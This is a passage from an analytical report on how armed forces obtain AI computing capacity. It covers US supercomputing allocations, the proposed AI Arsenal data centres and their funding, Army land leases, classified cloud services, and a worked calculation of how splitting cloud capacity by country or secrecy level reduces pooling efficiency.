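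The bottleneck claim is stronger as a forecast. In September Stanley said that "industry writ large" lacked capacity, and he wanted smaller, task-specific models to cut the cost of inference. Current restrictions may also be holding down demand. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or to an email inbox, and that a commercial model at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. If the department gave all its staff such tools, its needs would move towards the bottom of the table, where it would compete with commercial developers for whole data centres.

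### Israel's overloaded servers

The Israeli army ran out of ordinary server capacity before it turned to commercial AI on a large scale. Its internal cloud ran on its own servers and had applications for marking targets, watching live drone video and controlling fire. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined as users that the system became overloaded. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported this in August 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, and Responsible Statecraft also published his text as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

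Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing unit, said at a conference in July 2024 that her staff had responded by switching on every spare server in the army's warehouses and setting up another data centre. When that was not enough, she said, the army bought services from commercial cloud companies. A security source told Abraham that one intelligence system had crashed because it had 30 times as many users as before.

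The Israeli army's use of AI then grew quickly, according to leaked records. *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, an investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and The Guardian, reports that the army's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in October 2023 was seven times its level in the month before the war, and by March 2024 it was 64 times that level. Translation made up about half of the average month's use in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports an increase of nearly 200 times by March 2024, using internal company data and a different starting point.

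Both multiples are large partly because the army had used so little before. It began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023. Its overall use of Microsoft's servers rose much less, by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The figures are good evidence that demand changed suddenly, but they can't be converted into a number of chips.

The army said that its classified information and attack systems stayed on its own networks. Abraham's sources partly disagreed, saying that Amazon's cloud held intelligence from the mass surveillance of Gaza, including some that officers had used to prepare air strikes. The army wanted the cloud largely for storage, because it was keeping billions of audio files.

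An armed force that owned enough machines for a 30-fold surge would leave about 97 per cent of them idle in peacetime, so renting would be cheaper. But renting works only for computing that can be done outside the army's own networks. About a third of the Israeli purchases from Microsoft were for air-gapped systems, which are disconnected from outside networks. An army can run a supplier's software on such systems, but if it uses its own servers, it still has to provide them. Renting also makes a force depend on its supplier's decisions, as when Microsoft later withdrew services from an Israeli unit.

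### Whether armed forces need to pretrain

Most current military uses don't require a force to build a model from scratch, judging mainly by US experience. Far more staff took up generative AI once the US defence department offered commercial models instead of ones built in its own laboratories. Michael argues for using several suppliers because the leading model may change every month, and a model the military pretrained itself would age just as fast. Stanley told Congress that the department should draw on commercial innovation rather than compete with it. Private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025, which no defence ministry could match.

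The argument for pretraining is about control. Anthropic, which supplied the first leading commercial model on US classified networks, refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and began replacing its models. Vincent reports Michael as saying that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other suppliers by September. The following month, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. They see the dispute as one result of the US military outsourcing its weapons and technology needs to private firms for decades.

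Some military data also differ greatly from the text that companies train models on. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Big tech companies allegedly complicit in war crimes* recounts a Guardian report that Israeli intelligence's Unit 8200 developed a model similar to ChatGPT from intercepted Palestinian communications. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft helped while on reserve duty. But unusual data are a weaker reason to pretrain a model than control is, because fine-tuning can often teach an existing model a dialect or a type of radar image at a small fraction of the cost.

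A force can also gain much of this control without pretraining a model. It can take a model whose parameters are public, adapt it on secret data and run it without the developer's consent. Some developers of such models already have agreements to supply US classified networks. Pretraining is therefore necessary mainly for a state that doesn't trust foreign or commercial models, even published ones, and can pay for a new run every year or so to keep up. The United States is one of the very few states that could afford this. Stanley advised Congress against competing with industry, but the same statement includes plans for sites to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models".

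## Computers that armed forces own

The US Department of Defense owned large computers long before it had much use for AI chips. Since 1992 its High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) has bought supercomputers and shared them among the armed services and defence agencies. Most are for simulating physics. In 2026 the department asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars to build data centres for AI, but it had not received the money by early December.

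### How the US supercomputing programme works

The High Performance Computing Modernization Program serves the US Department of Defense's scientists, engineers and acquisition staff, who use its machines to design ships and aircraft, forecast the weather at sea and model chemical reactions. An army engineering centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi, manages the programme, and five supercomputing centres run the hardware.

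To get time on a machine, a user asks an approval official in their own service or agency to request an allocation for the project. Allocations on ordinary supercomputers are measured in core-hours, meaning one processor core for one hour, but HPCMP uses GPU-hours for its AI machines. A project that occupies a server with ten GPUs for an hour uses up ten GPU-hours, even if its program needs only one GPU. In fiscal 2023, an AI machine called SCOUT had 5,641,440 GPU-hours available. That is exactly 644 GPUs multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, with no allowance for maintenance.

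Projects with an allocation still have to queue for time on a machine. HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems* lists the queues on six machines as of late 2024, which have different priorities. On nearly all of the machines, jobs from urgent projects go first. Ordinary jobs have lower priority, and background jobs, which do not use up any of a project's allocation, go last. Most machines let an ordinary job run for up to 168 hours, or one week. A longer job has to save its state and queue again, so the 18-day training run in the earlier worked example would have to go through the queue at least three times.

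Large jobs often get less time. On Carpenter, an army machine, an ordinary job can use about 100,000 cores for a day or about 7,500 for a week. The limits for AI work on the navy's Narwhal are much tighter. A job in its machine-learning queues can run for 24 hours on one server, which has at most two GPUs. Those GPUs have 64 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to test small models but less than half of what it takes to load a 70-billion-parameter model.

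### Few chips for AI

The table shows the number of GPUs that HPCMP set aside for machine learning on the six machines. It excludes those meant for visualizing results.

| Machine | Servers for computing | GPUs for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 1,644 | None |
| Narwhal | 2,410 | 96 V100 |
| Nautilus | 1,480 | 128 A100 |
| Raider | 1,608 | 128 A100 |
| Warhawk | 1,092 | 80 V100 |
| SCOUT | 152 | 132 V100 and 512 T4 |

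SCOUT was the only one of the six designed mainly for AI. On the other five, about 2 per cent of the servers had machine-learning GPUs. All the GPUs were older models than the H100. Going by Nvidia's peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the 1,076 chips in the table together match about 150 H100s.

HPCMP puts its total capacity at more than 100 petaFLOPS, or 10^17 FLOP/s. About 100 H100s reach the same figure in 16-bit arithmetic, but the two numbers are not equivalent because supercomputer ratings normally count 64-bit arithmetic, which gives the extra precision many physics simulations need. AI training doesn't need that precision, so a machine can rank high among supercomputers and still be slow at training a model.

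Newer purchases have added some AI capacity. The navy's Blueback has 128 MI300A accelerators from the American company AMD, each about as fast as an H100, and the two Air Force machines due to enter service in 2026 have 64 H100s between them. These bring the total to the equivalent of roughly 330 H100s. If they could all work on one job, at 40 per cent utilisation, the worked example would take about a year and a half. These counts leave out HPCMP's restricted-access systems.

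### The AI Arsenal

The table converts the power of the AI Arsenal's three sizes of data centre into H100s, using the figure of 1.6 kilowatts per H100 from Amazon's site in Indiana. It also shows how long a data centre of each size would take to train the 70-billion-parameter example.

| Tier | Power | H100s | Time for the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | 100 megawatts or more | 62,500 or more | 3 days |
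| Regional centre | 10 megawatts or more | 6,250 or more | 29 days |
| Tactical unit | Up to 1 megawatt | Up to 625 | 10 months or more |

A 100-megawatt site could power about 80,000 H100 chips if each takes 1.25 kilowatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. Newer accelerators each draw more power, so the site would hold fewer of them, but they do more work per watt.

Stanley told Congress that several parts of the government would share the national centres, which are meant for pretraining and would stand beside power plants the armed services plan to build on their bases. The regional centres would serve intelligence agencies and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. These centres would mainly do fine-tuning, although, judging by the table, one could also pretrain a modest model in a month if it did nothing else.

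Tactical computing units would analyse drone video, intercepted signals and other sensor data close to the fighting. Stanley listed trucks, trains, ships and backpacks as places for them. A computer in a backpack could use only a tiny fraction of a megawatt, so this tier covers very different machines. They should be easy to move and replace, since some will probably be lost.

Stanley said new infrastructure had previously taken three to five years to come online. To avoid that delay, the department plans to use companies' existing capacity while it builds its own, so the AI Arsenal would depend partly on commercial machines in its first years.

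### A $46 billion request

The US Department of Defense requested $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal in its budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, approved to hold highly classified intelligence, and for the centres' first GPUs and supercomputers.

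Another line asked for $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which could easily pass for a different programme. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that both sums belong to a single request of $46.0 billion. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

| Amount | Type of spending | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
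| $4.2 billion | Procurement | DISA (the networks agency) |
| $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance | DISA |

Amazon's Indiana site cost $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, $29.5 billion would buy about 590,000 H100s and the buildings to house them. They would need about 940 megawatts, enough power for nine national centres. Hardened, guarded buildings cost more than ordinary ones, so the actual number of H100s would be lower. The overview also includes money for some facilities that contractors, rather than the government, would own and run.

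The department justifies the spending by saying that its units have been buying small, unconnected groups of GPUs as the need arose, which it calls inefficient and unaffordable. HPCMP's AI chips are few and spread over several sites, which supports part of this argument. But pooling the chips the department already owns would not produce a large training cluster, so most of the benefit would have to come from new ones.

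### Where the money stands

All $46.0 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. In June 2026, Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'* that two senior Republican senators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted the package would pass. President Trump called for it again on 12 November, but it was still unclear whether enough Republicans supported it, according to Rainey (2026) in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*.

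Nine days later Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time for reconciliation" (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*; Breaking Defense article on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page). His party opposed the package, but the Republican doubts support his assessment. Democrats were also due to take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which made the package unlikely to pass later.

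Congress could still put some of the money into the ordinary annual budget. A Senate draft does this for nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, and $9.4 billion of that goes to the Golden Dome missile defence project. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding among the areas that would get more than the administration's regular request. The list does not include AI infrastructure, but it is not exhaustive.

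According to the same statement, progress needs steady annual funding, and "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. This objection applies to the AI Arsenal. A single large payment could build the data centres, but electricity and staff cost money every year, and the chips need replacing every few years.

Neither of the two annual defence laws was final on 8 December. The authorisation act sets policy and approves spending levels, and the appropriation act provides the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published its negotiated authorisation text that day, alongside the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the texts still differed. Coons did not expect a final appropriation bill until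 2027.

Meanwhile, a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December was funding the department. Such laws normally continue existing programmes and bar new ones, so they are poorly suited to starting a construction project of this size. However, the department has some AI funding from a 2025 reconciliation act. Its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) relies on that funding, private investment and the Genesis Mission, a civilian research programme. The AI Arsenal could therefore begin on a small scale without the $46.0 billion.

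### What the law requires

Before the AI Arsenal existed, Congress required the department to expand its AI computing infrastructure, either on its own bases or through commercial clouds. The requirement is in Section 1532 of the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2024. Some of the new capacity must give users modern accelerators for training, fine-tuning and running large AI systems. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

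As Congress first passed it, the section required a roadmap of the department's computing needs over its multi-year budget plan, including the security standards the machines would have to meet. It set no minimum number of chips and provided no money. The department must consult the Department of Energy to avoid duplicating work at that department's research laboratories.

The section also requires the department to develop general-purpose military AI systems that work with text, sound and images. But "to the extent practical", the department must not use the new accelerators to develop systems that duplicate commercial or open-source products. This bar applies only to products that are readily available and that meet, or could reasonably meet, military security standards.

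The bar matters most for the AI Arsenal's national centres. An office assistant pretrained from scratch would probably duplicate commercial products that the department already uses. A model trained on secret intelligence is easier to justify, because no company sells one. However, the department could instead fine-tune a commercial model on that intelligence, and section 1532 explicitly allows it to start from commercial or open systems. The words "to the extent practical" leave most of this decision to the department.

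Congress amended the section in the fiscal 2026 act. The department must now consider energy needs and usage when it plans data centres on bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One national centre would draw as much power as a small city.

### Private data centres on military land

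The department owns a great deal of land, but much less than the 640 million acres that Stanley claimed in testimony to Congress. That figure, about 28 per cent of the United States, is the usual total for all federal land, most of which civilian agencies manage as forest, park and rangeland. The department's own holdings are in the tens of millions of acres at most, so Stanley almost certainly used the wrong figure. The mistake makes little difference to the plan, because a very large data centre needs only about a thousand acres.

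The army has begun to lease some of its land to private developers for data centres. These enhanced use leases cover property that it does not currently need but wants to keep. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) explains that they can last up to 50 years and that the government may keep ownership of the land and the right to inspect the site. The developer pays to build, run and eventually dismantle the data centre.

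In March 2026 the U.S. Army chose developers for data centres at two of its sites, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne would build at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The choice was conditional and opened exclusive negotiations. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that the leases would run for 50 years. MeriTalk reported planned starts in fiscal 2027 at Fort Bliss and fiscal 2029 at Dugway.

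In exchange for each lease, the army would get a dedicated part of the site's computing power, according to The Washington Times (2026). An army official said Fort Bliss would start with about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027 and need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. If the army got 5 per cent of the 3 gigawatts, it would have 150 megawatts, more than the minimum for a national centre.

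The reported cost seems too low for a site of that size. 李's article *以土地换算力*, on a Chinese financial news site, cites the Financial Times and puts the investment at about $2 billion per project. At the cost per megawatt of Amazon's Indiana site, $2 billion would pay for only about 64 megawatts, and 3 gigawatts would cost about $94 billion. The $2 billion may cover just the first stage, or the buildings without the chips. Until Carlyle commits far more money, the 100-megawatt stage is a better guide to what the army can expect.

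Electricity and local opposition could also slow the work. In May, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the army about residents' concerns over the Fort Bliss project's environmental impact, infrastructure demands and security (Escobar (2026), in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

The army's next offer, made in November 2026, gives priority to power supply. It invites proposals for nine more bases, with 25-year leases that the army may extend. The army prefers a power plant together with a data centre, will consider a power plant alone and will reject a data centre alone, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The deadline is 18 January 2027. In return, the army wants a more reliable energy supply for its bases (*Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers*, Federal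 News Network, 2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that a developer must be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails.

When the army leases land to a developer, it still owns the land and may get a share of the computing, or backup electricity, without paying for construction. The developer owns the machines, so the army's rights to use them depend on the contract. The developer sells the rest of the capacity to other customers.

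### France, India and China

Other countries have published much less about their military machines. France bought a classified supercomputer for its defence AI agency. In 2024 the armed forces ministry chose the French telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also built several of HPCMP's machines. The computer is near Paris and is not connected to the internet. So France controls the data and the schedule but relies on an American company for hardware. India is still only planning an AI cloud for its armed forces.

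China's armed forces have long experience of designing supercomputers. Their National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 until 2016. But it was installed at a national centre in Guangzhou that also serves civilian users, so it is better evidence of military engineering skill than of what the armed forces own. It was also built for scientific computing, before the current generation of AI models. Nobody outside China has a reliable public count of the accelerators its armed forces own, and their purchases of US chips are only partial evidence of the total.

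### What ownership secures and what it costs

An armed force that owns its computers decides who uses them and what runs on them, and no cloud company can withdraw the service in a dispute. It can keep secret data on government premises. A force that builds its own data centres can also put them farther from an enemy or harden them against attack. Stanley told Congress that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. Government ownership alone would not have made those buildings safer.

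The disadvantages of owning computers are greatest when the technology improves quickly. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017, and HPCMP was still running hundreds of them in late 2024. A V100 has about a ninth of an H100's peak speed for AI work. The H100 came out in 2022, but the Air Force machines that contain it were not due to enter service until 2026. Old chips can remain useful for physics simulations for years, but a force that trains new AI models on them falls behind commercial developers.

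Slow construction makes this worse. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the leading runs would use 125 times as much compute after three years, the shortest building time Stanley mentioned. A site planned for one of today's largest runs would then open with less than 1 per cent of the capacity needed for a leading run. The department could order the chips last, so that they were new when the site opened, but it has to settle the power supply and building size much earlier. The problem is smaller for fine-tuning and inference.

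Idle time is the other large cost. On the earlier estimates, buying chips and using them for four years is cheaper than renting only if they are busy well over half the time. HPCMP's background queue runs low-priority jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle, but a classified data centre has fewer people who are allowed to submit such jobs. Sharing the national centres among the armed services and intelligence agencies would keep more of the chips busy in peacetime, but in a crisis most of those users would probably need them at once.

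## Dedicated defence cloud capacity

An armed force can avoid building a data centre by paying a cloud company to set machines aside for it. The company buys and runs the hardware, and other customers can't use it. However, this capacity is harder to scale up or down than an ordinary cloud's, and preparing a classified job can take much longer than running it.

### One job from request to result

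Suppose a US Army intelligence unit wants a model to recognise a new type of missile launcher in Secret satellite images. It has 20,000 images and a commercial model with 70 billion parameters that handles images and text. If the model reads each image as 2,000 tokens and goes through the set five times, fine-tuning takes 8.4×10^19 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 64 H100s could do that in about 55 minutes.

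A military unit that wants cloud capacity first needs a contract. The US Department of Defense's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. JWCC sets the terms and a spending limit of $9 billion, and military users place task orders with one of the four companies. An order takes 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). A unit whose command already has a suitable order could skip most of that wait.

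Published totals for JWCC differ, partly because they measure different things. MeriTalk's *DISA reports growth in JWCC cloud orders* gives more than $3.9 billion in orders. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) gives $1 billion in obligations, the money legally committed so far. AFCEA quotes a DISA manager who valued more than 200 orders at just over $7 million. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, since Amazon's share of the obligated money alone is $564 million.

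In September 2026 DISA invited bids for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) had forecast the invitation for April to June 2026 and the award for a year later, so the project is running a little late. DISA also plans a companion contract, with awards in the third quarter of 2027, for infrastructure from companies other than the largest cloud providers. These could include firms that specialise in renting out GPUs.

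Because the images are Secret, the unit needs a service approved at Impact Level 6. Most JWCC work is at Levels 5 and 6. The service needs a provisional authorisation from DISA, granted after assessors test the provider's protections. The unit then needs an authority to operate (ATO), which requires assessors to check whatever it will add, including its data, software, settings and users. The provider and the unit keep monitoring the system afterwards, and a large change can require a new review.

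The unit doesn't have to prove again that the provider's buildings and servers are secure, but it does have to show that its own part of the system is, and many weaknesses lie there. In *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) interviewed officials from national technical authorities, who said that intruders very rarely get through the barriers between cloud customers. Breaches more often come from badly managed logins or wrong settings, which are usually the customer's responsibility.

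A provisional authorisation covers only the service it names, so a cloud provider can sell a new type of GPU server in its ordinary cloud well before a military unit may use it for Secret work.

The unit then has to move the model's weights (its 140 gigabytes of parameters) from a commercial network to the Secret network that holds the images. Staff have to check the files for malicious code and transfer them on a disk or through an approved one-way device. Copying takes about 20 minutes at one gigabit a second, and the checks and permissions probably take longer. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) excludes migration services from the contract. The providers may advise the unit, but it has to move the files itself or hire someone under a different contract.

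Only people with security clearance can work on the job. The same document normally requires the provider's staff to be US citizens, and those who support Secret services need a Secret clearance. The company needs clearance up to Top Secret. Cleared people must also label the images by marking each launcher's location. At two minutes an image, labelling takes 667 hours, or more than three weeks for a team of five.

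British suppliers have met similar obstacles. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) quotes Faculty, an AI company, as saying that a newer supplier can't provide a solution at all if its staff wait too long for security clearance. Faculty had seen clearances speed up, but it still called the security certification of small firms' computer systems "a key blocker".

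The fine-tuned model is easy to share only at the same level of secrecy. It may reproduce details of the images, so it remains Secret, and the unit can copy it to analysts on the Secret network. Before it could go to a less secret network, someone would have to certify that its 70 billion numbers contain nothing sensitive, which nobody can do by inspection. Putting the model on a drone also risks letting an enemy capture and study it. A Ukrainian official told Jarnecki that Ukraine's engineers had extracted AI models from captured Russian drones and servers and used them to develop countermeasures.

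The contract, labelling and approvals take weeks or months, while the computing takes an hour, so doubling the number of GPUs would save less than half an hour. Later jobs should go faster because the unit can reuse its task order, ATO and many of its labelled images.

### Degrees of separation

Cloud companies offer defence customers several levels of isolation. In a shared region, which is a group of data centres open to all customers, software and encryption keep each customer's work separate. A government-only region has its own machines and admits only public bodies and approved contractors. An air-gapped region also has no connection to the internet. The provider can also install its hardware inside a secure government or contractor facility, whose operator controls who enters the room.

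| Degree of separation | Who shares the machines | Usual US level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared region with extra controls | Any customer | 2 | Amazon's ordinary US regions |
| Government-only region | Public bodies and approved contractors | 4 and 5 | Amazon's government cloud |
| Air-gapped region | Users cleared for that level | 6 and above | Amazon's Secret Region |
| Provider's hardware in a secure facility | One agency or a few | 6 and above | CoreWeave and Leidos (planned) |

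Jarnecki reports that Britain lets officials use cloud regions abroad for data up to OFFICIAL, its lowest classification. The government published guidance saying so in February 2025 because some officials had avoided the cloud, wrongly thinking the rules were stricter.

Physical separation guards mainly against intruders crossing the barriers between customers, which seldom happens. An air gap has a broader benefit because it keeps the system off the internet, so someone who steals a password can't use it online.

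### Operating and planned capacity

Much of the capacity that companies announced in 2025 and 2026 does not exist yet, but Amazon's Secret Region for government users has been running for years. In June 2026 Amazon launched a similar service for defence contractors, according to Konkel (2026) in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. A contractor designing part of a secret weapon can rent Secret capacity from Amazon instead of maintaining its own classified computers.

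CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI developers, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos in July 2026. CoreWeave will put its AI platform inside sensitive compartmented information facilities, the sealed rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Leidos will deal with accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. The main constraint on this work is clearance rather than chips, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

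The largest plan came from Amazon and Nvidia in August 2026. They intend to build sites with 100,000 GPUs for US government work at Impact Level 6 and above (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). Even if each GPU only matched an H100, the sites would have about 300 times the AI capacity of the US Department of Defense's supercomputing programme, and more than 20 times the highest estimate given earlier of what Maven's language models needed on their busiest day. The armed forces would get only a share, because the GPUs are for federal and national security users in general. Amazon plans to install the two million other GPUs in the same deal during 2027 and 2028, which suggests a similar date for the government sites.

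In Britain, Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract with the Ministry of Defence in September 2025. The ministry will get an air-gapped version of Google's cloud that keeps its data in the country. The announcement described a system that Google would build, so it does not show that any capacity is in use. However, a senior official told the Defence Committee that a cloud for data classified as Secret had been operating on the ministry's own premises since early 2023. He did not say what it offered for developing AI.

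NATO has bought specific systems rather than one cloud for the whole alliance. In November 2025 Google announced a contract to supply an air-gapped cloud to a NATO analysis and training centre in Poland. Suppliers use the word "cloud" loosely. In 2021, for example, NATO chose the French company Thales to build Firefly, a system that troops can take on operations. Jarnecki points out that it pools resources and lets users serve themselves, but is neither scalable nor elastic.

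### Why separation reduces elasticity

A cloud is elastic because its customers share machines, so dividing the machines into separate groups makes each group less elastic. A simple calculation shows how much extra capacity is needed to make up for this.

Suppose ten users each need 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 100. (The standard deviation measures how widely demand swings around its average.) Each user wants enough capacity to cover the average plus two standard deviations, which is sufficient roughly 95 per cent of the time. If the users have separate machines, the total is:

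G = n × (m + k × s)

G is the number of GPUs, n the number of users, m each user's average demand, s the standard deviation of that demand, and k the number of standard deviations of headroom. Ten users need 10 × (100 + 200) = 3,000 GPUs.

If they share one pool and their demands are independent, busy users partly offset quiet ones. The standard deviation of the total then grows with the square root of the number of users:

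G = n × m + k × s × √n

The pool needs 1,000 + 2 × 100 × 3.16, or about 1,630 GPUs. Average demand is 1,000 GPUs in both cases, so the pool is busy 61 per cent of the time and the separate machines only 33 per cent. Separate capacity therefore costs about 1.8 times as much per hour of useful work. A provider that reserves machines for one customer will normally charge for them even when they are idle.

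Splitting the same ten users by country or by secrecy level gives results in between. In the table's assumed splits, two countries have five users each, and three secrecy levels have four, three and three users. When both splits apply, each country has two users at two of the levels and one at the third.

| Arrangement | GPUs needed | Average share in use |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1,630 | 61% |
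| Two countries | 1,890 | 53% |
| Three secrecy levels | 2,090 | 48% |
| Two countries, three levels each | 2,530 | 40% |
| Ten separate users | 3,000 | 33% |

A three-way split by secrecy removes about a third of the saving from pooling, and both splits together remove about two-thirds. A Secret system is allowed to process less sensitive data, so idle Secret machines could in principle take unclassified work. But the users would need clearance to log in, and their results would have to pass the same reviews as any other file leaving the network.

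The calculation favours the pool too much in one respect, because military users' demands aren't independent. A war makes many of them busy at once. If r is the correlation between any two users' demands, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, the formula becomes:

G = n × m + k × s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the pool needs about 2,480 GPUs. With a correlation of 1, it needs 3,000, the same number as without pooling. A cloud that serves only armed forces therefore saves money in peacetime but has little spare capacity in a crisis.

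A public cloud can absorb a military surge because most of its customers have unrelated needs. If the ten military users shared a pool with 990 similar civilian ones, their extra 2,000 GPUs would be less than 2 per cent of the pool, even if all ten surged together. In practice, AI developers also tend to want more chips at the same time, so a real provider would have less spare capacity than this example suggests. But the comparison explains why the Israeli army could multiply its use of commercial AI services within months, and why it could not have done so on a cloud that only it used.

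Merging national clouds is difficult for legal as well as technical reasons. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft together, and Jarnecki reports that at one stage they could not run a shared digital platform because their classification and encryption rules seemed unclear or incompatible. Fiott and Calcara (2025), in *Counting on the Cloud?*, describe the same tension across NATO, where allies want compatible systems but also sovereign control of their data. They recommend a federation, in which national clouds stay separate but follow common standards. That would make data easier to exchange, but it would save GPUs only if one ally could also run its jobs on another's idle machines.

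### The case for dedicated capacity

India has several partial defence clouds but no common one. *An Indigenous Unified Defence Cloud* (Walia, 2025), a paper for the government-funded Indian think tank MP-IDSA, lists an army cloud for personnel and operational records, a navy platform for exchanging data, and a limited cloud for all three services that is still in development. These systems use different protocols, depend on foreign hardware and software, and can't easily run AI.

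Walia, a naval officer, proposes classified data centres that the three services would share. They would have air gaps, shielding against electromagnetic attack and three levels of access, for headquarters, commands and units. Smaller servers at forward bases and on ships would keep working if the enemy cut the links. A new Defence Cloud Authority, with its own line in the defence budget, would certify and oversee the systems.

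The pooling calculation supports part of this plan, because three services need less spare capacity if they share machines, at least in peacetime. The demand for self-reliance is harder to meet. Walia would admit foreign technology only after security clearance, vulnerability tests and source-code inspection, and would buy hardware only from certified vendors. India does not make accelerators that can compete with Nvidia's, and a foreign manufacturer has little reason to show its code to one customer. If India enforced the rule strictly, the cloud might be secure but short of AI chips. Walia also doesn't estimate how many chips the cloud would need or what they would cost.

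A report by the British Defence Committee recommended that the Ministry of Defence map its computing power, its secure cloud services, its data centres and its access to semiconductors and leading AI models, and identify the weaknesses that could hold back military AI. The ministry had promised a Secret cloud by 2022 and one for higher secrecy levels by 2024. The committee found that the ministry had missed the 2022 target, and the software company Palantir said that the new date for the Secret cloud was the end of 2024.

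Besides counting machines, such a map would need to show each user's average demand, how much it varies and whether the users are busy at the same times. Without these demand figures, a ministry deciding how much capacity to reserve could easily buy a dedicated cloud that stands idle in peacetime and is too small in wartime.

Dedicated capacity has a clear advantage for work that can't leave a secure network, because even a modest military pool is better than a separate small cluster for each unit. The argument is weaker for unclassified office work, which can run in a government-only region where many more users share the machines.

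### Dependence, foreign law and cost

Jarnecki distinguishes concentration from dependence, which critics of cloud companies often conflate. A customer is *concentrated* if it gives most of its work to a few providers, even though it could use others. It is *dependent* if it has few alternatives, or if switching would cost too much. JWCC spending is concentrated, since four companies hold contracts but Amazon's share of the money is 55 per cent and Microsoft's is 28 per cent, according to Washington Technology. The department would also be dependent on these two companies if it could not easily move its work elsewhere. The successor contract would require providers to support moving data and applications in standard formats, according to Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*.

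European governments are also concerned that the largest providers are American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the world cloud market. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad. Jarnecki considers this risk overstated, and providers told him that strong encryption partly protects against such demands. Encryption helps most when only the customer holds the keys. Data in use are harder to protect, because a GPU normally has to decrypt them before training on them.

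He is more concerned that a provider could stop serving a government, or that the US government could order it to. The providers he interviewed said they would not switch off national security customers, and he found no public case in which one had done so on its own initiative. Microsoft came close to doing so two months before his paper appeared, when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

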